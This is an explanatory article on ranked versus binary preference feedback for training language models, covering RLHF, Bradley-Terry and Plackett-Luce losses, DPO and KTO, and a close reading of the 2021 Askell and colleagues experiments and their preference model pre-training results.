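# Ranked versus binary preference feedback for aligning language models

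## Kinds of feedback and how a model learns from them

Preference feedback is human judgement about a language model's answers, which developers use to train the model to be more helpful and less harmful. A person may rank several answers from best to worst, choose the better of two, or accept or reject a single answer. These forms differ in how much they cost to collect and in what a model can learn from them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitating good examples, while learning from binary distinctions worked only slightly better. The meaning of this result depends on how "ranked" and "binary" are defined, and researchers use both words loosely.

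### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. After this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after only this first stage, gives the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

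The simplest way to train a model further is imitation learning. People write good answers, and the model learns to predict them token by token, just as it learned to predict web pages. This method doesn't use bad answers. But good answers take time to write, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that easier skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model-written answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a preference model, which many papers call a reward model, on these rankings. They built it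 by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, which scores an answer to a given prompt.

In the last stage the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the preference model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $r(x,y)$ for the score, $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to it. The training then maximises the average of

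$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The subtracted term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it, the language model could move towards strange text that the preference model scores wrongly because it is unlike its training data. Contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time.

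RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside imitation learning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, supplies the score.

### Five ways to record a judgement

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and the model produces four answers. Answer A explains clearly that air scatters blue light more than red. B is correct but rambling, and C is correct but curt. D wrongly attributes the color to reflection from the sea. Assume their true qualities are 2, 1, 0.8 and −2, on a scale where anything above 0 is good enough for a user. Annotators don't see these numbers, but a careful one might produce the following records.

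| Format | Record | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject label | A yes, B yes, C yes, D no | Which answers are good enough | All differences among A, B and C |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 1 | The rough level of each answer | The small difference between B and C |
| Pairwise comparison | A over B | The order of those two | The size of the gap; whether either is any good |
| Graded comparison | A slightly better than B | The order and the rough gap | Whether either is any good |
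| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | The order of all four | The sizes of the gaps; whether any is good |

The accept-or-reject labels take four quick decisions, but they give the excellent A the same label as the merely adequate C. The full ranking separates B from C, but it doesn't show that the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between C and D. It also doesn't show whether any of the answers is acceptable. If every quality score were 5 points lower, all four answers would be dreadful and every accept-or-reject label would become "no", but the ranking would stay the same. Lambert notes that this happens in real data too, where the winner of a comparison is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

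Developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any ratings they collect as extra information. One project may use several formats. For example, Ouyang and colleagues trained on rankings, but for evaluation they also had contractors rate each answer from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts.

Developers also tend to collect more detail than they use. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let workers mark how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and ignored the strengths of the rest. Developers can turn ratings into pairs as well. According to Lambert, the procedure for the UltraFeedback dataset pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

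Binarisation turns a richer judgement into a two-valued one, and it cannot be reversed. The ranking of the four answers shows that A beats B, but that order cannot be recovered if both answers are simply labelled "yes".

### Three meanings of "binary"

When a paper calls its feedback binary, it may be describing the task, the label or the number of answers on the screen.

A binary task has only right and wrong answers. For example, a Python function either passes its tests or fails them. Askell and colleagues contrast these tasks with ranked ones such as summarising, where answers have many levels of quality. They concede that the distinction can be unclear, because code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality looks more like a continuum.

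An accept-or-reject label is binary because the annotator has two options for a single answer, even when the task is as open-ended as writing a poem. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "binary" in this sense for its training signal, which marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable.

A pairwise comparison is binary in the sense that it involves two answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes a "binary comparison protocol" in which annotators choose between two answers and then grade their choice on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Bai and colleagues instead call their comparisons binary because they have discarded the grades.

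Either kind of feedback can be used with either kind of task. An annotator can give a summary a thumbs up, which is an accept-or-reject label on a ranked task. A researcher can pair a function that passes its tests with one that fails, which is a pairwise comparison on a binary task. Askell and colleagues trained on pairs, which they call "binary comparisons", for their ranked tasks, and put their right-or-wrong tasks into pairs too so that one training method would work for both. Their main experiment therefore varied the kind of task and held the format of the feedback fixed, though its headline result could easily be mistaken for a comparison between full rankings and thumbs-up-or-down labels.

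Confusing the different meanings of "binary" makes compatible findings look contradictory. Askell and colleagues found little benefit in binary discrimination on tasks with right and wrong answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues studied binary labels on single answers, mostly in open-ended conversation, and found that this signal can match or beat training on preferences.

The ambiguity of "binary" also makes papers seem to agree when they don't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a paper on simulated robots, argues that "binary preferences" are limiting because each one conveys a single bit of information. This doesn't support the 2021 result, because the robot paper's binary preferences are pairwise comparisons, the same format from which Askell and colleagues' successful ranked models learned. The robot paper proposes using ratings instead.

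Lambert describes a related confusion about preference models for mathematics and code. Some researchers train a model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and call it an outcome reward model. That term properly refers to a model trained on individual answers, each labeled correct or incorrect. A model trained on pairs is still an ordinary preference model, regardless of where the pairs come from.

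### How comparisons become scores

A preference model has to give each answer a number, although its training data contain only choices. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

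In the example, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A to B. The chance is 55% that they prefer B to C, whose scores differ by only 0.2, and 98% that they prefer A to D.

Training starts from a model whose scores are poor and adjusts them to fit the recorded choices. For each pair it computes a loss, a number that is small when the scores agree with the choice:

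$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

Here "good" means the answer that the annotator preferred. If the scores are 2 and 1 and the annotator preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the second, it is 1.31. Equal scores give 0.69 either way. When the preferred answer scores much higher than the other, the loss is close to zero and the pair has almost no further effect on training. When the preferred answer scores lower, each extra point of difference adds about one to the loss, so the pairs that the model gets most wrong affect training the most.

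A single comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, but many comparisons can reveal this, because people disagree more about close cases. If annotators choose A over B in 73% of judgements, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's. Bai and colleagues tested how well score differences predict how often people prefer an answer. The predictions were very accurate for a preference model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and slightly too cautious for one trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harm.

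Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result of either formula. Because the annotators' comparisons don't set a zero point either, developers have to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Graded comparisons need a small change to the loss. The *Llama 2* loss includes a margin that requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the annotator called the preferred one significantly better.

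### How a ranking becomes pairs

The same loss handles a full ranking once it is split into pairs. The ranking A, B, C, D contains six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between 4 and 9 answers at a time, so each ranking gave them 6 to 36 pairs.

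However, the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the preference model overfitted after a single pass, because each of nine answers could appear in eight separate updates. It learned quirks of its training examples and predicted new judgements less accurately. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss. This also saved computation, since the model then had to process each answer only once.

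With the assumed qualities as scores, the average loss over the six pairs is about 0.22. Nearly half of the total comes from B over C, the pair closest in quality. Splitting a ranking into pairs weights every pair equally, and the close pairs, where an annotator is most likely to be guessing, can strongly affect the scores.

The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices: the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In the example, those choices have probabilities of 59%, 54% and 94%, so the complete order has a probability of about 30%, compared with 4% if the order were picked at random. With only two answers, Plackett-Luce is identical to Bradley-Terry.

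### Training without a separate preference model

RLHF needs a preference model and then a delicate round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both and train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the RLHF objective with its penalty for drift. For the model that best satisfies this objective, the score of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The loss keeps its shape, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

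$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,\hat r_{\text{bad}} - \hat r_{\text{good}}}\right), \qquad \hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both scores are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with a stronger effect when the current scores put the pair in the wrong order. DPO still needs two answers to the same prompt and a choice between them. KTO, the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, instead learns from accept-or-reject labels on single answers.

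## The 2021 experiments on ranked and binary tasks

A developer who has pairs of good and bad answers can discard the bad ones and train a model to imitate the good ones, or train a model to tell good from bad. The second method takes more work, because the developer must then use that model to improve the one that writes the answers. Askell and colleagues wanted to know when the second method does better, and by how much. They compared the two methods on nine datasets, using language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters to see whether any advantage grew with model size.

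### Two ways to train on the same pairs

Both methods started from the same pretrained language models and the same pairs. The preference model takes a prompt with an answer and produces a score at the final token. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss described above, and a test pair counts as correct if the model scores the good answer higher.

The imitator trains only on the good answer in each pair. If $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, the loss is

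$$L_{\text{IL}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum leaves out the tokens of the prompt, because the imitators did considerably better when they trained on the answer alone.

An imitator doesn't produce a score, so Askell and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to each answer. They counted a pair as correct if the good answer had the higher average log probability per token. They used the average because each extra token tends to lower the total, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Suppose a summary of 20 tokens has a total log probability of −40 and one of 30 tokens has −54. The short summary has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average, at −1.8 per token against −2.0. Averaging noticeably raised the imitators' accuracy where answers differed in length, so the experiment partly measured how well this scoring rule extracts a judgement from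 a model that learned to write.

Some of the datasets consist of questions with two possible labels, such as "true" and "false". For these, the researchers appended each label to the question and paired the two resulting sequences. If the question is whether the narrator of "I broke into a building" did something wrong, the good sequence is that sentence followed by "wrong", and the bad one is the same sentence followed by "not wrong". The imitator trains on the good sequence. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that pairs are not the natural format for these datasets, and that a model could more simply predict whether a single answer is correct.

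### Six tasks with right and wrong answers

The largest binary dataset concerned code. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with unit tests. They removed each function's body, kept its opening line and description, and had code models of up to 13 billion parameters each write eight new versions. They ran the tests and paired versions that passed with versions that failed. They left the human-written code out of the pairs because a preference model could otherwise have scored well by recognising human style without learning to judge correctness.

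For the final test the code models wrote 100 samples for each function, and each method ranked them. What matters to a programmer is whether the top sample works, and how that changes with the number of samples to choose from. Put the $N = 100$ samples in order of score, and let $c_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If someone draws $k$ samples at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it works is

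$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With $k = 1$, the ranking has no effect, and the formula gives the share of samples that pass. With $k = 100$, only the top-ranked sample counts. A good ranking should therefore produce better results as $k$ grows.

Lambada, a reading test introduced in *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016), consists of narrative passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Each passage has one right answer. The imitation model trained on the right word, while the preference model trained on comparisons between the right word and wrong ones.

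The other four binary tasks come from Ethics, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Each has yes-or-no labels:

- **Justice:** is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying that they deserve something?
- **Deontology:** is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a reasonable duty for someone in this role?
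- **Virtue:** does the person in the scenario show this character trait?
- **Commonsense:** did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

Moral questions often have answers between right and wrong, but these datasets contain few such questions. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided dilemmas, had several workers relabel each example, and discarded the examples on which the workers disagreed. The tasks are binary partly because the researchers removed cases that would have made them look ranked.

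### Three tasks with levels of quality

Learn to Summarize uses human judgements from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Labelers read a Reddit post and two short summaries, and picked the better summary. Askell and colleagues trained on 64,000 of these pairs and tested on 29,000. The judgements are noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues checked agreement, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This noise keeps any model well below perfect accuracy, whereas a model could conceivably judge tested code perfectly.

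The Utilitarianism part of Ethics is about how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. Workers wrote and ranked pairs of scenarios, and other workers ranked them again as a check. One pair ranks eating an apple that turned out to be sour above eating a laundry detergent capsule that turned out to be sour. Hendrycks and colleagues chose comparisons for this part because well-being comes in "distinct shades", and used yes-or-no labels for the rest. This part has about 23,000 pairs.

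HellaSwag, the third ranked task, is harder to classify because by most definitions it has one right answer. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the beginnings of video captions and how-to articles and asked which ending comes next. One ending is the real continuation. A language model wrote the others, and the researchers kept those that another model could not easily distinguish from real text. They gave each question four endings, though Askell and colleagues describe three. People choose the real ending more than 95% of the time, and the dataset doesn't rank the wrong endings.

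### The results

Askell and colleagues subtracted the imitator's accuracy from the preference model's at each model size, then averaged the differences separately for ranked and binary tasks. On the ranked tasks, the preference models were much more accurate and often gained more from extra size. On the binary tasks, the two methods performed about equally, with at most a slight edge for the preference models, and improved with size at about the same rate.

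| Dataset | Class in the paper | Good item | Bad item | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Binary | Model-written function that passes its tests | Model-written function that fails | Little difference |
| Lambada | Binary | The right last word | A wrong word | Little difference |
| Ethics: Justice, Deontology, Virtue, Commonsense | Binary | The right label | The other label | Little difference |
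| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | The summary a labeler preferred | The other summary | Preference model |
| HellaSwag | Ranked | The real ending | A model-written ending | Preference model |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | The more pleasant scenario | The less pleasant scenario | Preference model |

In the code experiment, both methods got better at finding working functions as the models grew. But some of the preference models became less accurate when they had more samples to choose from, which Askell and colleagues call a failure of robustness. The preference models had learned to separate typical passing code from typical failing code, but a larger set of samples is more likely to include a broken function that the preference model scores very highly.

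### Why imitation falls behind on ranked data

Askell and colleagues' explanation is that imitation has no good way to use middling answers. Training only on the best answers wastes most of the data, while training on the rest as well teaches the model to produce mediocre work. A preference model can use every answer, because a middling one is informative both when it loses to a better answer and when it beats a worse one.

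In the blue sky example, the four answers had true qualities of 2, 1, 0.8 and −2, and the ranking A, B, C, D gives six pairs. Answer A wins three of them, B wins two and C wins one. An imitator that trains on the winner of every pair therefore trains on A half of the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. If it copies them in those proportions, its answers average about 1.47 in quality. An imitator that trains on A alone would reach 2, but would use only a quarter of the answers. Neither imitator trains on D, so neither learns that it is wrong to explain the blue sky as a reflection of the sea.

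In this example, better answers appear more often, so the proportions do contain the ranking. That helps only when the same answers appear in many comparisons. If each prompt has a single pair, every winner appears once, and the imitator cannot learn from these data whether a winner was excellent or only less bad than its rival.

Other researchers had noticed parts of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues point out that ordinary training on human examples pushes a model to give probability to all of them, including the poor ones, and treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of error. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) explain in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that in robotics and video games, an imitator usually does no better than the person it copies, while a model that learns from ranked demonstrations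 can do better. The ranking shows the direction in which quality increases, and the learner can continue in that direction. Their method needs no human ranking because it adds more and more noise to an imitator's behavior and assumes that the noisier versions are worse.

In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) write that even an infinite supply of expert behavior can't show a learner how to rank all other behavior. They add that a learner that starts with only preferences needs a great many of them. Preferences suit summarisation well because the language model can already write passable summaries and only needs to learn which ones people like.

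### Why the two methods tie on binary tasks

The same explanation probably accounts for part of the tie on binary tasks, because every correct answer is equally good and a model trained by imitation can copy all of them without copying anything mediocre. But for most of these tasks, the losses explain the tie more simply.

Take a question with two labels. A language model turns a number for each possible next token, called a logit, into a probability. Write $z_A$ for the logit of the right label and $z_B$ for that of the wrong one. Once the model has learned that one of the two labels always follows, the other tokens hardly matter, and the imitation loss becomes

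$$-\log \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,z_B - z_A}\right)$$

This is the preference model's loss, $\log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$, with logits in place of scores. The imitator never trains on a sequence that ends in the wrong label, but training lowers that label's probability just as strongly because the two probabilities must add up to one. The preference model therefore has no extra information. The methods differ in details, since the imitator reads the answer from the logits and the preference model reads it from a new output layer, but a large gap between them would have been surprising.

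Lambada works in much the same way. When the last word is a single token, the imitation loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{w \neq w^*} e^{\,z_w - z_{w^*}}\Big)$$

where $w^*$ is the right word and the sum runs over every other token in the vocabulary. The imitator compares the right word with all the wrong ones at once, while the preference model compares it with the few in its training pairs.

Only the code task gives the preference model information that the imitator clearly lacks. There are so many possible functions that training on one that works does little to lower the probability of a particular version with an error. The preference model trained on such errors directly but still gained little over the imitator.

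The finding that binary discrimination adds little to imitation comes from six datasets, but five of them were very unlikely to show anything else. The sixth used code models that had already trained on a large amount of Python, so they were strong imitators before the experiment began, which left less for a preference model to add. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI reported clear gains from training a model to tell right from wrong solutions in school mathematics, and Askell and colleagues discuss this contrast.

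### How far the ranked results depend on rank

The ranked tasks have the reverse problem, because they differ from the binary ones in several ways that favor a preference model.

HellaSwag is the clearest case. A language model wrote every wrong ending, as Askell and colleagues note, and people wrote every right one. A preference model trains on both, so it can learn to recognise machine-written text. The imitation model trains only on the human-written endings, so it can't learn this shortcut. The researchers took care to prevent the same shortcut in the code task.

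Zellers and colleagues had shown how strong the shortcut can be on SWAG, an earlier dataset of the same kind. The language model BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, and it still scored 74.8% when they showed it only the endings of the stories. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, against 25% for guessing. They built HellaSwag to make such clues harder to find, and BERT's larger version scored only 47.3% on it. That was still well above chance, and the largest model in the 2021 experiments was more than a hundred times the size of BERT. Some of the preference models' lead on HellaSwag may therefore have nothing to do with levels of quality.

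HellaSwag has a single right answer, which suggests that it is a binary task. If it is counted as one, the results no longer divide neatly by task type. Preference modelling would clearly beat imitation on a binary task, and only two ranked tasks would be left to support the main finding. Askell and colleagues call the distinction between ranked and binary tasks ambiguous, and with only nine datasets, reclassifying one changes the overall pattern.

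Utilitarianism poses a different difficulty because its good and bad items are whole scenarios. An imitator learns to write about pleasant events, but at test time it has to judge pleasantness by how predictable the text is. A dull sentence about a bad day may be more predictable than an unusual sentence about a good one. Elsewhere in the paper, Askell and colleagues score answers by $\log \left(P(a \mid q)/P(a)\right)$, where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. This measures how much more likely the question makes the answer, which cancels some of the advantage of common phrases. The same correction can't be applied to a scenario with no question before it. The imitator's low accuracy here may come as much from the scoring method as from what it learned.

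Learn to Summarize avoids most of these problems. People compared real attempts at the same task, and the losing summaries don't share a single recognizable source, because the samples came from several models and from the people who wrote the posts. This task provides the best evidence in the study that models learn something from comparisons that they don't learn from imitating the winners.

Work by Stiennon and colleagues also supports the 2021 result. They used a preference model to train a language model to write summaries, not just to judge them. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained by imitation. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters, but the remaining gap is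 still large. The comparison differs slightly from the 2021 one because these imitation models copied summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, rather than the winners of comparisons.

Askell and colleagues measured how accurately each method judges answers, a task that preference models are trained for and imitation models are not. The code test came closest to measuring output, since choosing the best of 100 samples is one way to produce an answer. The researchers expected the advantage on ranked tasks to carry over to reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

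### Readings the experiments do not support

The experiments kept the format of the feedback the same and changed the task, which also changed the length of the answers, the noise in the labels, the amount of data and the source of the bad examples. The result therefore can't support advice on what to ask annotators, though people often shorten it to "ranked feedback beats binary feedback" and use it that way.

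To compare the formats, a researcher would need some annotators to give each summary a thumbs up or down and others to compare the same summaries two at a time, then train one model on each set of judgements at equal cost. Nobody in the 2021 study gave both kinds of judgement on the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) came closer by collecting both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses.

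The results also do not show that accept-or-reject labels are barely better than imitation. A developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data on summaries has binary labels on a ranked task. None of the nine datasets has that combination, so the experiments did not test how well such labels work. Askell and colleagues' explanation suggests that they could help, because the rejected summaries contain information that imitation learning discards. It also suggests that they would help less than comparisons, because a thumbs up does not distinguish an excellent summary from an adequate one.

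The paper's success on summaries came from pairwise comparisons, so it would also be a mistake, despite the word "ranked", to cite the paper in favor of ordering four or nine answers at a time. The result leaves open whether the model would have learned more from a full ranking.

The code experiment covered one way of using test results, a pairwise preference model that ranks finished samples, which added little to code models that were already good. Test results were not used as a reward, so the experiment does not show that they are of little use in training. Elsewhere in the same paper, binary data was the better choice for an extra stage of pre-training.

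## Why binary labels transferred better in pre-training

Preference models usually have few human judgements to learn from, because each judgement takes a person's time. Askell and colleagues tried to get more out of these judgements by adding a stage called preference model pre-training. After its usual training on text, the language model trains on millions of pairs from public websites, where people have already voted on each other's writing or corrected it. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on the small set of judgements they care about. Binary labels in the middle stage gave better results than the ranked pairs the researchers had made them from.

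### Pairs from votes and corrections

| Source | Training pairs | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | Answer with the higher score | Another answer to the same question |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | Comment with more upvotes | Another comment at the same point in the thread |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | Section after an editor removed suspected vandalism | The same section before the repair |

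On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, an answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. The researchers paired two answers only if their scores differed. An answer with 3 upvotes outranks one with 1, but answers with 100 and 120 upvotes tie.

The researchers then fine-tuned on seven of the datasets from their main experiment: Learn to Summarize, HellaSwag and the five parts of Ethics. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised the accuracy of models above about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs it helped less, and small models hardly benefited.

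Pre-training on the preference loss alone helped only when there were very few fine-tuning examples. With more examples, the model ended up less accurate than one that had skipped this stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model was learning trivial features such as length. They added the imitation loss on the better text in each pair, with equal weight, and the combination helped consistently. Imitation alone made almost no difference.

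### The binarisation step

For every ranked pair in which A beats B, binarisation produces two new pairs:

- GOOD:A beats BAD:A
- BAD:B beats GOOD:B

Each new pair contains the same text twice, with a different label in front each time, and the model learns to score the right combination higher. The labels still depend on the original pairing. In the blue sky example, the pair "A beats C" would label C "BAD", although C is a correct answer.

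After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models with binary pre-training were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models with ranked pre-training, and after 5,000 pairs they were on average about 2 points more accurate. The results varied widely between tasks. The outcome surprised some of the researchers because a preference model has to rank answers by score, and ranked pairs train it to do that directly.

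Their explanation is that a ranking learned from one source may have to be "unscrambled" for another. Suppose forum voters like thorough answers and rank the four blue sky answers B, A, C, D, while the developer wants short ones and ranks them C, A, B, D. A model that has learned the voters' order must reverse three of its six pairwise judgements. If it has learned only that A, B and C are good and D is bad, it has nothing to reverse and only has to learn how the developer orders the top three.

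The loss function shows why binarised pairs leave the order open. Write the score of a labeled answer as $f(y) + g(\ell, y)$, where $f$ depends only on the answer $y$ and $g$ measures how well the label $\ell$ fits it. For the pair "GOOD:A beats BAD:A", the preference loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,g(\text{BAD},A) - g(\text{GOOD},A)}\right)$$

The term $f(A)$ appears on both sides and cancels. The model learns from binarised pairs which label each text should get, but the preference loss never directly pushes one answer's score above another's. Fine-tuning can then set that order with less to undo from pre-training.

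### A test with 676 symbols

Askell and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data, where they could control how much two rankings disagreed. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order and used that order as the target for fine-tuning. Each "answer" was one combination repeated several times, and the better of two answers was the one whose combination came earlier in the order.

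They made four other rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times, and pre-trained a separate model on each. They pre-trained a fifth model on binary data that labeled the first half of the target order good and the second half bad. They then fine-tuned all five models, and one with no preference pre-training, on the target order.

The number of swaps is easier to interpret as a share of wrong judgements. If a share $m$ of the symbols has moved to random places, the share of pairs in the wrong order is roughly

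$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,m(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m^2$$

because a pair with one moved symbol is reversed about a third of the time, and a pair with two moved symbols about half of the time.

| Pre-training data | Symbols moved | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs with no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 swaps | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| 40 swaps | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| 160 swaps | 38% | 23% | 0% |
| 640 swaps | 85% | 45% | 0% |
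| Good and bad halves | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The more scrambled the pre-training order was, the more fine-tuning examples the model needed. Beyond some level of scrambling, pre-training was worse than no pre-training at all. The binary data did about as well as the moderately scrambled order with 40 swaps.

That is a good result for such coarse labels. Someone who knew only which half each symbol belonged to, and guessed the rest, would order 75% of pairs correctly. The order with 40 swaps gets 93% right, and the one with 160 swaps gets 77%. The binary model transferred about as well as the model trained on the 40-swap order, even though its data ordered no more pairs correctly than the 160-swap order. This suggests that a missing order is easier to repair than a wrong one.

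However, the binary labels in this test came from the target order, so none of them was wrong. In the real experiment, the ranked and binary data both came from forum votes, so any disagreement between voters and the fine-tuning task affected both. A closer imitation would make the binary labels by splitting the scrambled orders at the middle, which would give about 42% of the symbols the wrong label after 640 swaps. The synthetic test shows that a badly mismatched ranking can do harm and that coarse but correct labels can beat it. It doesn't show whether binarising a mismatched ranking, as the researchers did with the forum data, makes it less harmful.

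### Other reasons the binary version may have won

Binarisation doubles the number of pairs. Askell and colleagues describe pre-training as one pass through each dataset, so the binary models probably trained on twice as many pairs, made from the same texts.

The added imitation loss also works differently on the two kinds of data. In a ranked pair, it trains the model only on the better answer. In binarised data, the winning sequences are "GOOD:A" and "BAD:B", so the model learns to write both answers, each with its label. Since the imitation loss was essential for transfer, this difference could help explain why binary labels transferred better.

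The fine-tuning tasks may also have favored the binary version. Four of the seven are the yes-or-no parts of Ethics, whose pairs have almost the same form as "GOOD:A beats BAD:A". A model trained to match labels to texts on millions of examples has practised the skill these tasks require, regardless of how well it ranks texts.

Resemblance clearly mattered in another of the paper's experiments. The researchers replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag, where a machine wrote every wrong ending, and somewhat better to summaries, many of which are also machine-written. On Ethics, which has no machine-written text, the results were mixed.

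### Pre-training at larger scale

Bai and colleagues put all their preference models through the same pre-training stage, using the same three sources. They refer to the 2021 paper for how they prepared and labeled the data, so they presumably used binary labels too. They adopted the method as part of an unchanged setup, which suggests confidence in it but doesn't test it again. The choice may also have made little difference to their finished models, because the binary advantage had already shrunk to 2 points at 5,000 human comparisons and their main dataset held about 140,000.

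Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs in *WorldPM*, a much larger study from Alibaba's Qwen team. They cite the 2021 finding in favor of binary data and write that they follow it. But the training they describe applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of answers ordered by votes, with no GOOD or BAD labels. In the terms of the 2021 paper, this is ranked pre-training, which transferred less well than binary. "Binary" in *WorldPM* seems to mean only that each comparison involves two answers.

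Ranked pre-training still worked well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without this pre-training, and tested whether it could tell correct code and mathematics from incorrect. The gains below are in percentage points and are corrected for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Comparisons | Gain on code | Gain on mathematics |
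|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | −1.6 |

As in 2021, the stage helped most when there was little data for fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models before any fine-tuning. More pre-training data made models of every size better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On questions with a known answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve on any test. When the models had to predict the overall preferences of people or an AI judge, more data brought no steady gain and sometimes made the predictions worse.

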